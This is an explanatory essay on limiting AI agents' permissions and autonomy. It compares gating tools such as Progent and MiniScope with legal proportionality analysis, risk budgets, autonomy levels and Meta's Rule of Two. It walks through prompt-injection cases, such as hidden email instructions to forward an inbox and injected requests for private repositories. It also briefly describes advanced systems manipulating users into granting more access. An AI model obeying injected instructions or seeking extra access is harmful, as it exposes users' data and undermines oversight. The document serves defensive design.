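When the software chooses a chain, it adds a penalty for risk. A high-risk tool scores four points, which the software multiplies by a number the company chooses. At the default of 2, a high-risk tool makes a chain count as eight steps longer, so the software will choose a much longer chain to avoid one. At 0.5, the tool adds only two steps. With that setting, in half of the tasks that needed authorisation, the software chose a shorter chain with a high-risk tool, hid the tool because nobody had authorised it, and left the agent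 stuck.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 tasks with 100 tools, using a simple program that followed any injected instruction it could. When the program was given every tool, all the attacks succeeded. When it was given only the tools useful for the next step, regardless of risk, 25% succeeded. With risk-aware gating at the default penalty, no attack succeeded and the program completed every task. The attack success rate also fell from 25% to zero with seven language models. When an attacker could forge the required facts, the attacks again succeeded 25% of the time.

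The perfect score is less convincing than it looks because Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and the design prevents an agent from calling a hidden tool. The benchmark also sets a low standard for authorisation. It lets the tool that reads an email establish that deleting the email is approved, whereas an office might reasonably want a person to decide that.

### Rules that tighten automatically

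*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits both which tools an agent can call and what arguments it can pass to them. A language model writes a set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software compares each new version with the old one. The new rules take effect at once unless they allow something the old ones didn't, in which case someone has to approve them.

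In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice, which are to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The agent needs to read more mail and post to Slack, so an approver has to widen its permission rules. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the rules tighten automatically to allow posts only to that name. One of the messages contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. Forwarding would require wider rules, so the approver can refuse.

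On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another set of simulated attacks, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. In both tests, the approver accepted every request for wider rules, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so a careful user would face few interruptions.

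Shi and colleagues report that the agents performed their legitimate tasks about as well as before. Luo and colleagues also tested Progent, with rules they wrote by hand for each type of task. The agents completed 76.3% of tasks, compared with 79.4% when they had every tool, and carried out a high-risk action in 20.5% of injection cases. The two attack results are hard to compare because Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules and counted any high-risk action.

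*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attack could still put false amounts in the invoice summary. It also warns that malicious tool results could lead the system to loosen its own rules. Shi and colleagues' approval step guards against this, but only if the approver sometimes refuses.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that calculates the least sensitive set of the services' OAuth scopes that covers the calls an agent plans to make. The software treats a scope as more sensitive if it allows more tools. The user approves any new scope, and the software blocks calls that the approved scopes don't cover.

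In tests with invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, commercial language models doing the same job as MiniScope found the best set of permissions only 70% to 83% of the time. MiniScope identified six real connections between agents and services that had too much access. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation at a rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. It cannot stop extra calls within an approved scope, so an agent allowed to send one email could send another to the wrong person.

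The table compares the main results. The tests differed too much for the figures to rank the methods.

| Method | Task success | Remaining exposure | Needed access withheld, or approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 78.2%, against 79.4% with every tool | High-risk action in 6.1% of injection cases | User approval in 6.8% of sessions |
| Task-based scoping | Compared permissions with labels, without running an agent | 15.6% of weighted exposure | Needed permission withheld in 23% of tasks |
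| Risk-aware causal gating | 100% | No successful attacks, or 25% with forged facts | None at the default penalty |
| Progent | 76.3% in PRISM's tests | Attack success of 1.0% and 3.9% in its own tests | Approval for 6% of rule changes |

### How this compares with minimal impairment in court

These experiments can provide evidence that courts rarely have. In *Edwards Books*, nobody could test a wider religious exemption in Ontario for a year and count how many shop workers lost their common day off, so the judges had to compare the real law with imagined ones. A company can run the same task with and without a tool and compare the results. PRISM's 512 trials for each test set would take about 3.6 hours if run one after another. A reviewer therefore has less reason than a court to defer to a guess that a narrower permission would fail.

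The security methods are weaker at measuring harm. Risk-aware causal gating treats read-only tools as low risk, and Luo and colleagues did the same in two of their three test sets. So neither would treat an agent's access to every message about sick leave as a serious problem, even though European data protection law requires a justification for it. Noyan does better by putting permission to read a database in the most dangerous group.

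A reviewer could use the same experiments but measure harm by how many people's messages the agent can open, how sensitive those messages are and how long the agent can read them, rather than by the number of high-risk tools. The EDPS guide lists similar factors for legislation. The experiments would still show which tools the task needs, but the least harmful set might be different.

Courts can also consider a wider range of alternatives than PRISM or MiniScope. PRISM can only remove tools that the agent already has, so it would not suggest moving the personnel messages to a closed folder. MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given. If the plan includes emailing every supplier, MiniScope finds the smallest permission for sending those emails, and the user has to notice that a summary doesn't require emailing anyone.

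Neither p nor h includes the cost of an alternative. Sorting years of personnel messages into a closed folder, for example, might take somebody a week. A reviewer could allow for such costs, as Canadian courts do when they accept a range of reasonable alternatives. But avoiding the work saves the company money and leaves its employees' messages exposed, so the reviewer should ask for an estimate instead of accepting the company's word that the alternative is impractical.

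Consulting the people affected can strengthen a Canadian government's case, and it could also help a company find less intrusive options. The employee who sorts the shared inbox may know that nearly all the suppliers would send invoices to a separate billing address if asked. The agent could then work from that address and would not need access to the shared inbox.

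## Weighing the remaining risk against the benefit

Suppose a company wants an agent to warn it when an employee is likely to resign, so that it can start recruiting early. In trials, the agent makes useful predictions only if it reads everything employees write in their work email. This permission satisfies both least privilege and the necessity test, because no smaller permission is enough for the task. The company should probably still refuse it, because a few weeks' head start on recruitment is too small a benefit to justify reading everyone's messages.

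A reviewer can reach that conclusion only at the balancing stage, which has to compare things as different as privacy and recruitment time.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to give this comparison a structure. He starts from what he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, turns this into a formula for the weight of one principle, i, against another, j:

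Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

For the resignation agent, i is the employees' privacy and j is the company's interest in planning its recruitment.

| Symbol | Meaning | Judgement in this case | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iᵢ | How seriously the measure interferes with i | Serious: the agent reads every message | 4 |
| Wᵢ | How much i matters in general | Equal to j | 1 |
| Rᵢ | How reliable the evidence of that interference is | Certain | 1 |
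| Iⱼ | How seriously j would suffer without the measure | Moderate: posts stay empty for longer | 2 |
| Wⱼ | How much j matters in general | Equal to i | 1 |
| Rⱼ | How reliable the evidence of that loss is | Plausible | ½ |

Alexy grades an interference as light, moderate or serious, with values of 1, 2 and 4. He finds the same levels in the reasoning of German judges. The Federal Constitutional Court treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with the producers' trade, and in Alexy's view a total ban would be a serious one. He scores evidence as 1 if it is certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false.

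The result for the resignation agent is 4 / (2 × ½) = 4. This is above 1, so privacy prevails. The company's interest would prevail if the result were below 1, and a result of exactly 1 would be a stalemate.

Moving any input by one step doubles or halves the result. If better trials made the benefit certain, the result would fall from 4 to 2, and the company should still refuse.

### How one step can change the answer

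The decision is closer for the invoice agent. The necessity test left two options, closing the personnel folder or limiting the agent to messages from listed suppliers. The second option exposes fewer people but succeeds two percentage points less often. Because the task is monthly, the first option would give the manager about one more usable summary every four years, but the agent would also read messages every month from people who have nothing to do with the invoices.

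Two modest changes of judgement can reverse the decision. Suppose the reviewer grades both the extra intrusion and the extra benefit as light. The intrusion is certain, but the evidence for the two-point gap is a small trial, so the gap is only plausible. The result is 1 / (1 × ½) = 2, and the reviewer should choose the supplier list. If a larger trial confirmed the gap, the result would be 1, a tie. If the reviewer then decided that a missing summary does moderate harm, perhaps because suppliers stop delivering when the company pays late, the result would be ½ and the reviewer should choose the wider permission.

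When the risk and the benefit weigh the same, which Alexy calls a stalemate, he lets the legislature choose whether to act. A company doesn't have a legislature's mandate, so the burden of justification should decide the tie. In this case, that means the agent gets the supplier list.

The formula can also be used to infer the judgement behind a past decision. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's criminal ban on cannabis even though it found the evidence for the ban's necessity only plausible. If the harm to public health without the ban would have been serious, the lower half of the fraction is 4 (serious) × ½ (plausible) = 2. Since the court upheld the ban, Alexy infers that it cannot have considered the interference with liberty more than moderate. A company could check its own past decisions this way. If it let an agent read messages about sick leave for a serious but only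 plausible benefit, it must have considered the intrusion no worse than moderate, though the employees may disagree.

This inference depends on the values 1, 2 and 4. If the levels scored 1, 2 and 3 instead, the lower half would be 1.5, and even a moderate interference would have defeated the ban. Alexy prefers doubling because it makes a right harder to override as the interference becomes more severe. He also describes a nine-level version and applies it to a life sentence for throwing a cigar stub into the street. With doubling, the prisoner's freedom has a weight of 256. If the levels run from 1 to 9 and the judge subtracts the lower score from the higher, its weight is 8.

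When a company conducts its own review, the reliability score (R) makes access easier to justify the less the company knows about the danger, because R measures how good the evidence is rather than how likely the harm is. A company that has never studied how often its agents leak data might score its evidence at ¼, so a serious leak would count for no more than a light one. A reviewer who puts the burden of proof on the requester should score the evidence of harm at 1 unless the requester can show that the harm is unlikely. The reviewer should account for a carefully measured 2% chance of a leak by lowering I rather than R.

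### Risk tokens and the price of a secret

Security researchers have addressed the same problem by assessing the risk of granting access. One early proposal came from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. American officials classified documents by how much damage disclosure could do, but JASON wanted a system based on the risk of each transaction, according to The Washington Times (2004). Showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy, although the document is equally secret in both cases.

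JASON proposed measuring this risk in tokens. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, so people would have a reason to choose the safer form. But Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues point out in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007) that JASON offered no method for calculating how many tokens any other kind of access should require.

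Cheng and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, supplied a method. A conventional multi-level system refuses access to anyone whose clearance is too low or who has no recognised need for that category of information. Their version estimates a risk instead:

risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure

They divide the probability into two parts. P₁ is the probability that a person gives in to temptation, which increases with the sensitivity of the information and decreases with the person's clearance. P₂ is the probability that a person discloses something by accident, and the organisation tolerates such accidents less from people with little need to know. The combined probability is P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂.

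The organisation then sets two risk boundaries. It allows access below the lower one and refuses access above the upper one. Between them, people may go ahead if they pay from a personal line of "risk credit". Suppose disclosure of a report would cost $1 million, and there is a 2% chance of disclosure through temptation and a 1% chance through carelessness. The combined probability is 2.98%, so the risk is $29,800. If the boundaries are $10,000 and $100,000, the reader gets the report and pays $19,800, the excess over the lower boundary.

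The organisation weighs the benefit later, by periodically comparing what people achieved with how much risk they took and rewarding those who got the best return. Cheng and colleagues also suggest a market in which employees could buy and sell units of risk. The researchers admit that their probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access decision is a guess and that their method at least makes the guess explicit.

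In *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (2013), Salim, Reid and colleagues extended pricing to ordinary permissions, partly with hospitals in mind, where refusing a doctor access to a record can endanger a patient. They cite research by Røstad and colleagues on eight Norwegian hospitals that let staff override a refusal. Staff used the override for 17% of all record accesses, and 74% of staff had permission to use it. Of the active records that staff opened in one month, 54% had been opened through an override, which was more exceptions than anyone could realistically check.

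Under Salim and colleagues' scheme, each person has a limited budget, and every access uses some of it. Access uses a base amount if the person's role includes the permission, and more if it doesn't. Suppose a nurse has 100 units, and opening a record uses 1 unit on her own ward and 4 elsewhere. In an emergency, she can open a record from another ward without waiting for approval, but she can open at most 25 of them before her budget runs out, so she could not copy the whole database.

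### Why pricing worked badly for people

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reviews the difficulties that the designers of these schemes recognised. Users have to think about prices in every task, which adds work. They may spend whatever is left of a budget just before it expires, as departments do at the end of a financial year. Somebody also has to set a price for every operation.

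The prices affect behaviour only if people care about saving. In the budget-aware scheme, employees had a reason to save because running out of budget made an audit more likely. Salim and colleagues found that fuzzy multi-level security gives the largest allowance to people with the highest clearance, so they can do the most damage if they turn dishonest. That system also does nothing about people misusing permissions they already hold.

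According to *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control*, researchers had also paid little attention to how large budgets should be, concentrating instead on how to build them into access control. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* adds that a malicious user may do damage before any countermeasure takes effect.

Agents avoid some of these difficulties. A program can compare prices at every step without getting tired, and a budget that refills by the minute leaves no surplus to use up at the end of the year. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so separate software has to enforce the limit, and someone still has to choose the prices.

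### Elastic least privilege

The October 2026 paper *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* adapts these ideas to agents. An agent starts with little access and can obtain more for a while, at a price. The scheme has five main parts:

1. The owner sets a baseline, which the agent always holds at no cost, and an envelope, which is the most it can obtain without a change of policy.
2. Each permission above the baseline has a weight: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access.
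3. A multiplier rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The combination in the paper's example comes from Meta's Rule of Two and consists of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent's session has one of these properties and 3 when it has two. The software refuses the third at any price.
4. Each extra permission is a lease that expires. In the example, the longest lease is 60 minutes for reading and 20 minutes for writing.
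5. The agent pays from a budget that refills over time. If the budget reaches zero, the software withdraws everything above the baseline.

Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is:

cost per minute = multiplier × total weight of the extra permissions

The agent from the previous section has to fix a failing software build. Its baseline lets it read public comments, which are untrusted input because anyone can write them. Reading the project's code adds no new property, so it uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the public project adds a way to change something, which gives the session two of the three properties. Reading and writing together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240 units from a budget of 600.

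The agent can save most of this by reading first. Six minutes of reading uses 9 units. The agent then requests write access, and the surcharge for a second request in a short time raises the rate for writing by about 22%. The two permissions together use about 14 units a minute. If the agent finishes in another six minutes and gives both back, it has used 93 units in all.

The surcharge matters more in an attack. In the paper's second simulation, hidden instructions lead an agent to request one private code repository after another. The rate charged to its budget climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The agent obtains eight repositories and holds each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget runs out. The owner receives one alert about 22 requested repositories, instead of 22 separate prompts that are easy to approve without reading. The agent cannot publish the code because of the forbidden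 combination, not because of the budget.

Both simulations use numbers chosen to illustrate the scheme, so they are not evidence that it works. The paper proposes the design and leaves testing to later work. The biggest unknown is whether a language model will respond sensibly to the prices. It might ignore them, or it might save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. The paper suggests comparing four groups of agents: one with no information about privilege, one instructed to prefer low privilege, one that can see prices, and one that can see prices and has an enforced budget.

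Even if agents respond well, the price reflects only part of what has to be balanced. The weights reflect what an agent can change, so reading a public web page and reading a medical record both have a weight of 1. Sensitive data raises the price only through the multiplier. The calculation leaves out the benefit, so write access has the same price whether the agent is repairing a hospital's appointment system or changing the colour of a button. The owner has to consider the benefit separately when setting the envelope and the budget, or when deciding whether to let an agent exceed them.

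### What makes the remaining harm serious

The EDPS's *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019) tell lawmakers to assess the scope, extent and intensity of an interference. Five factors matter most when a reviewer grades the harm from an agent's permission.

| Factor | Lighter | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Three suppliers | Every employee |
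| Data | Invoice amounts | Health, pay, disciplinary matters |
| Duration | Ten minutes | Until somebody remembers to withdraw it |
| Reversibility | A label that anyone can remove | A message sent to a stranger |
| Certainty | A small, well-measured chance | An effect on every run |

Alexy's formula has no separate term for the number of people affected, which makes that number hard to account for. An agent might read one line of trivial information about each of 5,000 people, or one person's entire medical history. If the reviewer averaged the harm across everyone affected, a serious harm to one person could be hidden. It is safer to grade the effect on the worst-affected person first, then let large numbers raise that grade but never lower it.

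How long access lasts matters less for reading than for writing. A short lease limits how long an agent can keep altering files, but an agent can copy a mailbox in the first minute. Elastic least privilege partly accounts for this. After an agent's access to sensitive data expires, its session keeps the label "sensitive data", because the agent may still have the contents in its working memory.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes counting the residual loss from each of an agent's effects toward a limit for each period. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that a budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but a disclosure can happen in seconds. It therefore goes further and recommends forbidding any power whose misuse nobody can undo, or requiring approval each time the agent uses it.

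A reviewer can often make an agent's mistakes easier to reverse without narrowing the permission. If the company keeps backups, an agent that deletes the wrong folder causes an afternoon's work instead of a permanent loss. If the mail system holds outgoing messages for an hour, somebody has time to stop a bad one. Either safeguard could move the harm from serious to moderate and halve the result of the formula. No similar safeguard can undo an employee's embarrassment once a colleague has read about her illness.

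The required evidence should increase with the stakes. Under Alexy's second Law of Balancing, the more heavily an interference weighs, the more certain its factual basis must be. A manager's own estimate of the time saved may be enough for an agent that reads a meeting-room calendar, but it shouldn't be for one that reads health records.

### Whether privacy and benefit can share a scale

Many philosophers and lawyers doubt that this kind of weighing is rational. Jürgen Habermas argues that there are no rational standards for it, so judges weigh arbitrarily or follow habit without reflection. Others object that the values being weighed are incommensurable, meaning no common unit can measure them. For example, a company can count the hours an agent saves, but it has no obvious way to express an employee's privacy in hours.

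Alexy replies with the case of a German satirical magazine, *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression, because it might discourage the magazine from publishing similar work. The court found that "born murderer" did moderate harm at most, since it belonged to a running joke in which the magazine also called the federal president a "born citizen", and that this could not justify damages. It let the damages for "cripple" stand because that insult was humiliating and did serious harm.

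On Alexy's account, the judges compared how much each interference mattered from the point of view of the constitution. They did not have to work out how many marks an insult was worth. A shared point of view and a rough scale are enough for this comparison.

Companies have no constitution to supply a shared point of view for weighing risk against benefit, but the EU Charter can supply one when an agent handles personal data. It protects both personal data and the freedom to conduct a business, so a reviewer can judge how much each matters under the same document. Where no such law applies, the organisation would have to write its own statement of what it values and how much. If two departments used different statements, their results would not be comparable.

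The reply is convincing for clear cases such as the resignation agent, but much less so for close ones. Two people who both accept the Charter may still disagree about whether reading ordinary office email is a light or a moderate interference. Alexy regards this as disagreement, not incommensurability. That may be right, but for the invoice agent a difference of one level can decide the outcome, and the formula provides no way to determine who is correct.

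A related criticism is that the arithmetic hides moral choices. In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*, Stavros Tsakyrakis criticizes the pretense that proportionality analysis can do without moral reasoning. Kai Möller argues that finding the correct extent of a right requires moral argument, but not necessarily balancing. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, Alexy accepts that moral argument is indispensable. Judges could not have called the second insult serious without a view about human dignity. But he thinks any sound argument about a right must consider how badly the measure harms it and how much would be lost without the measure. Each number in the formula stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", that somebody has to defend with reasons. Borrowing a phrase from the Israeli judge Aharon Barak, Alexy says that proportionality analysis introduces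 "order into legal thought".

This defence supports only a limited use of the numbers, which is to show which judgements the decision depends on. The judgements themselves need written reasons, because nobody can check a "4" on its own. If the reviewer writes "serious, because the inbox contains messages about sick leave and the employees expected only the accounts team to read them", the employees have something specific to dispute.

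The same criticism applies to the weights in elastic least privilege, which has a weaker defense against it. One write permission counts as much as three read permissions. The paper acknowledges that the absolute values are arbitrary and relies mainly on their order. That order is enough to make an agent prefer reading to writing, but it can't establish whether nine read permissions are as troubling as one administrative permission, even though the budget treats them as equal.

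### Whether balancing lets rights be traded away

Even if people can weigh values rationally, they may give up something that a right should protect. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* identifies two main criticisms of balancing, one of which is that it deprives fundamental rights of the force they ought to have. In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Alexy attributes a version of this criticism to Habermas. Under the weight formula, a company may read every employee's messages once it finds a use for them that is valuable and certain enough, so the employees' right protects them only against uses that aren't very profitable.

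Alexy has two answers. One is that doubling makes a severe interference very hard to justify. He considers the public humiliation of a disabled person so grave that hardly any competing reason could outweigh it. The other is that a principle can have infinite weight, which makes it an absolute limit. The EDPS similarly treats some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, as absolute, so nobody may balance them against anything. The right to data protection is not absolute, and a sufficiently important aim can justify limiting it.

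These answers assume that an impartial judge assigns the grades, and the protection depends on how independent whoever assigns them is. A company reviewing its own agent has an interest in calling the benefit serious. Because each grade counts double the one below it, raising the benefit from light to serious cuts the result to a quarter, which works against the people affected. Four light benefits added together might also look like a serious one, and Alexy's formula has no rule against adding them.

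Ralf Poscher suggests an alternative to balancing, which is to guarantee each right a minimum that no benefit can override. Alexy objects that this would allow a serious interference for a trivial reason as long as the minimum remained intact. His objection is sound if the minimum replaces balancing, but a company can use both. It could decide in advance that no agent may read messages between employees and the company doctor, then balance every request that doesn't involve those messages. The resignation agent would still fail the balancing test, even without access to the doctor's messages.

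## Setting the agent's autonomy and the limits no task can lift

Suppose the accounts manager likes the agent's monthly invoice summaries and now wants it to pay the invoices too. The company has to decide whether to give the agent access to the payment system and, if so, whether it may pay on its own or must wait for the manager's approval. Autonomy is a second permission, so the manager should have to justify it separately from the access.

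### Levels of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded automation back to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the user's role. That paper illustrates the levels with a user who asks an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. The AEPD cites the five-level scale but reduces it to four arrangements.

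| Level | User's role | What the agent does | AEPD's arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans the work | Agent proposes, person operates |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, shares the tasks and lets the user take over at any time | Agent and person collaborate |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks the user which topics to explore | Agent operates, person is consulted or approves |
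| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a login or reaches a consequential step | Agent operates, person is consulted or approves |
| 5 | Observer | Writes the whole report while the user can only watch or switch it off | Agent operates, person observes |

Combining levels 3 and 4 hides a difference that matters for permissions. If the agent consults the manager before preparing the payments, the manager can mention that one supplier is in dispute. If the agent only asks the manager to approve a payment of €4,200, the manager may not think of the dispute.

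The AEPD wants the controller to set the agent's degree of autonomy for each use of personal data, justify the decision with evidence and document it. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could also issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. Under such a scheme, a company that let an agent summarise invoices unsupervised would have to reconsider the agent's autonomy before connecting it to a bank account.

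### Whether a person could approve the important steps

The necessity question applies to an agent's autonomy as well as its access. An agent does not need to take consequential steps without approval if it could do the task equally well with a person approving them.

Suppose the agent would pay 40 invoices a month, and trials suggest it gets one payment in 200 wrong. Without supervision, it would make a wrong payment about every five months. If the manager checked each payment and caught nine mistakes in ten, a wrong payment would get through about every four years. Checking would take 30 seconds per invoice, or 20 minutes a month. Suppliers allow 30 days for payment, so waiting a day for approval wouldn't make any payment late. The agent can do the task just as well with approval, so unsupervised payment fails the necessity test.

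The answer would be different for an agent that restarts a hospital's booking system when it crashes at three in the morning. Waiting for someone to wake up and approve the restart could take too long, so the agent needs the autonomy to act alone. The company can instead reduce the risk by narrowing the agent's access, for example by letting it restart the system but not change the settings.

Feng and colleagues see two other possible reasons for full autonomy. A person's involvement might make the result worse, for instance if the information is too complex for them to follow. Or the agent might work in a closed environment where its mistakes affect nobody outside. Feng and colleagues still think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

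A person doesn't have to approve every step. The AEPD suggests requiring approval for four kinds of action:

- high-impact actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision about someone's healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's area of work
- actions the user has chosen to check, such as purchases over a certain amount

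The invoice agent could therefore search and read without interruption but would have to stop before paying.

The law also limits autonomy directly. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, which require safeguards. An agent would probably need one of those exceptions to reject job applicants without human involvement, but not to pay undisputed invoices.

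Feng and colleagues propose measuring how much autonomy an agent can handle by finding the least help it needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short, a user gives it simple approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it reaches that rate.

A reviewer setting permissions needs to know how much supervision the task can tolerate. An agent that pays invoices correctly on its own would reach level 5 in this test, even if approval would take only 20 minutes a month. The reviewer should run the trials in the opposite direction, starting with a person approving every consequential step and removing approvals only where they make the agent fail or finish too late.

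Approval reduces harm only if the approver sometimes refuses. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a simple approval from its user first. If the user readily approves, the two agents pose similar risks. People who see many approval requests also tend to stop reading them, so the company should require approval only for steps that matter.

A company could relax supervision as an agent builds up a good record, but the record needs to be long. If the agent makes 300 payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At 40 payments a month, that would take more than seven months. Even then, a clean record with ordinary invoices is little evidence of how the agent would handle a message written to deceive it.

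### Capability control, from superintelligence to office software

Supervision works only as well as the supervisor does, but capability control doesn't rely on someone checking each step, because it limits what a system is able to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He described four methods, and each has a rough equivalent for present-day agents.

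| Bostrom's method | How it works | Equivalent for an office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | The system can affect the world only through approved channels | An isolated computer with no internet connection |
| Limited abilities | The builders restrict the system's intelligence or information | A small language model that can do little except extract invoice details |
| Tripwires | Automatic tests shut the system down at signs of danger | Software that stops the agent if it starts opening data in bulk |
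| Incentives | The system's surroundings make cooperation its best option | A budget that an agent uses up by holding risky permissions |

Bostrom thought capability control could help only for a while, because a sufficiently intelligent system might overcome the limits placed on it. He thought people would eventually have to shape such a system's goals. A company choosing permissions for an invoice agent has a more modest problem, which is mainly to contain mistakes and prompt injection.

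In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) consider how to prevent AI systems from causing great damage that people can't easily stop. Ideally, they would base the limits on each system's capabilities and tendencies. But researchers have not agreed which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or how advanced they would have to be. The playbook therefore concentrates on three things outside the model that an organisation can control now:

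1. The deployment context is the use and its setting. A military system that transliterates archive documents poses a different risk from one that helps to select targets.
2. Affordances are the resources the system can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account.
3. Permissions are the authorisations to use those resources.

Stix and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the affordances and permissions its task needs, which is similar to the necessity test. They also recommend considering every action an affordance could make possible, then using permissions to restrict the harmful ones. For example, an agent that can create cloud accounts may be able to give itself more computing power or privileges.

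Listing the possible actions helps even when nobody knows the probabilities, whereas calculating expected harm in the necessity test requires them. Used alone, however, the list would rule out almost everything, because an agent that can send any email could in principle send a disastrous one.

Stix and colleagues also warn that highly advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. This is a strong reason to set some limits that users can't lift. Stix and colleagues would reject deployment for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

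OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, uses the term "least agency" for a similar principle, which is to avoid autonomy that a task doesn't need. If a fixed program can copy the amount due from a standard invoice form, the company doesn't need an agent for that step.

Developers also isolate agents from their surroundings. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.3-Codex coding agent with network access off by default and let it edit files only in the active workspace. Both limits are useful because restricting file edits contains damage to the computer, while restricting network access contains leaks of data.

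### The Rule of Two

Some powers are acceptable separately but dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a ceiling for one such combination. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes input from untrustworthy sources
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

The reason is that the most serious prompt injection attacks need all three properties. Hidden instructions have to reach the agent, and the agent has to have access to something valuable and be able to act. If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously, so it should act only if a person approves its actions or there is some other reliable check on them.

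Meta gives three hypothetical designs that follow the rule:

| Agent | Properties it has | How the designer limits the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Reads the web and knows the user's private details | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only links returned by trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | Reads the web and submits forms | The browser is isolated, with no saved logins and little private data |
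| Internal coding agent | Has access to live company systems and can change them | The agent reads only material from trusted authors |

The invoice agent that only writes summaries complies with the Rule of Two. Anyone can email the shared inbox and the messages are private, but the agent can't send or change anything. Once it can also make payments, it has all three properties, so the manager has to approve the payments. The necessity test also required approval, but that result depended on an estimated error rate and the time needed for checking. The Rule of Two would require approval even if the trials had found no mistakes.

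An agent can sometimes move between permitted combinations during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that uses the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally when it starts using internal systems.

The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum that organisations must always meet. Its example of a forbidden design is an agent that reads unchecked email, has unrestricted access to the user's sensitive information and acts automatically, for instance by replying. The authority considers the rule only a starting point because the rule covers security. An agent could comply with it and still use outdated information about someone, or more information than the task requires.

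Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes. The coding agent in the table could accidentally delete a live database without breaking the rule. The rule also works poorly for background tasks, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could do the checking. It presents the rule as necessary until agents can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so this limit could change as the technology improves.

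### Permissions that combine across agents

The Rule of Two applies to one agent at a time. Suppose the company divides the invoice work between two agents. A reading agent goes through the inbox and writes a list of amounts due. A paying agent pays whatever is on the list and never sees an email. Each agent complies with the rule unless the company treats the list as untrusted. But together they have all three properties, and a false invoice could be paid.

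Parisel's theory of least autonomy offers a method for finding such combinations before anything goes wrong. It starts by placing every resource in a tree that represents the company, with branches, divisions and teams. The distance between two resources is:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a score from 1 to 2 for how sensitive the resources are. Before F is applied, two resources in the same team are 1/128 apart, while two that share only the company are 1/2 apart.

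The method links one agent to a second if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The distance between the resources they use must also reach a threshold the company sets. An agent's effective autonomy includes the permissions of every agent it can influence. The software checks whether these permissions are too far apart for one agent to hold. It also checks whether one linked agent can approve the other's access.

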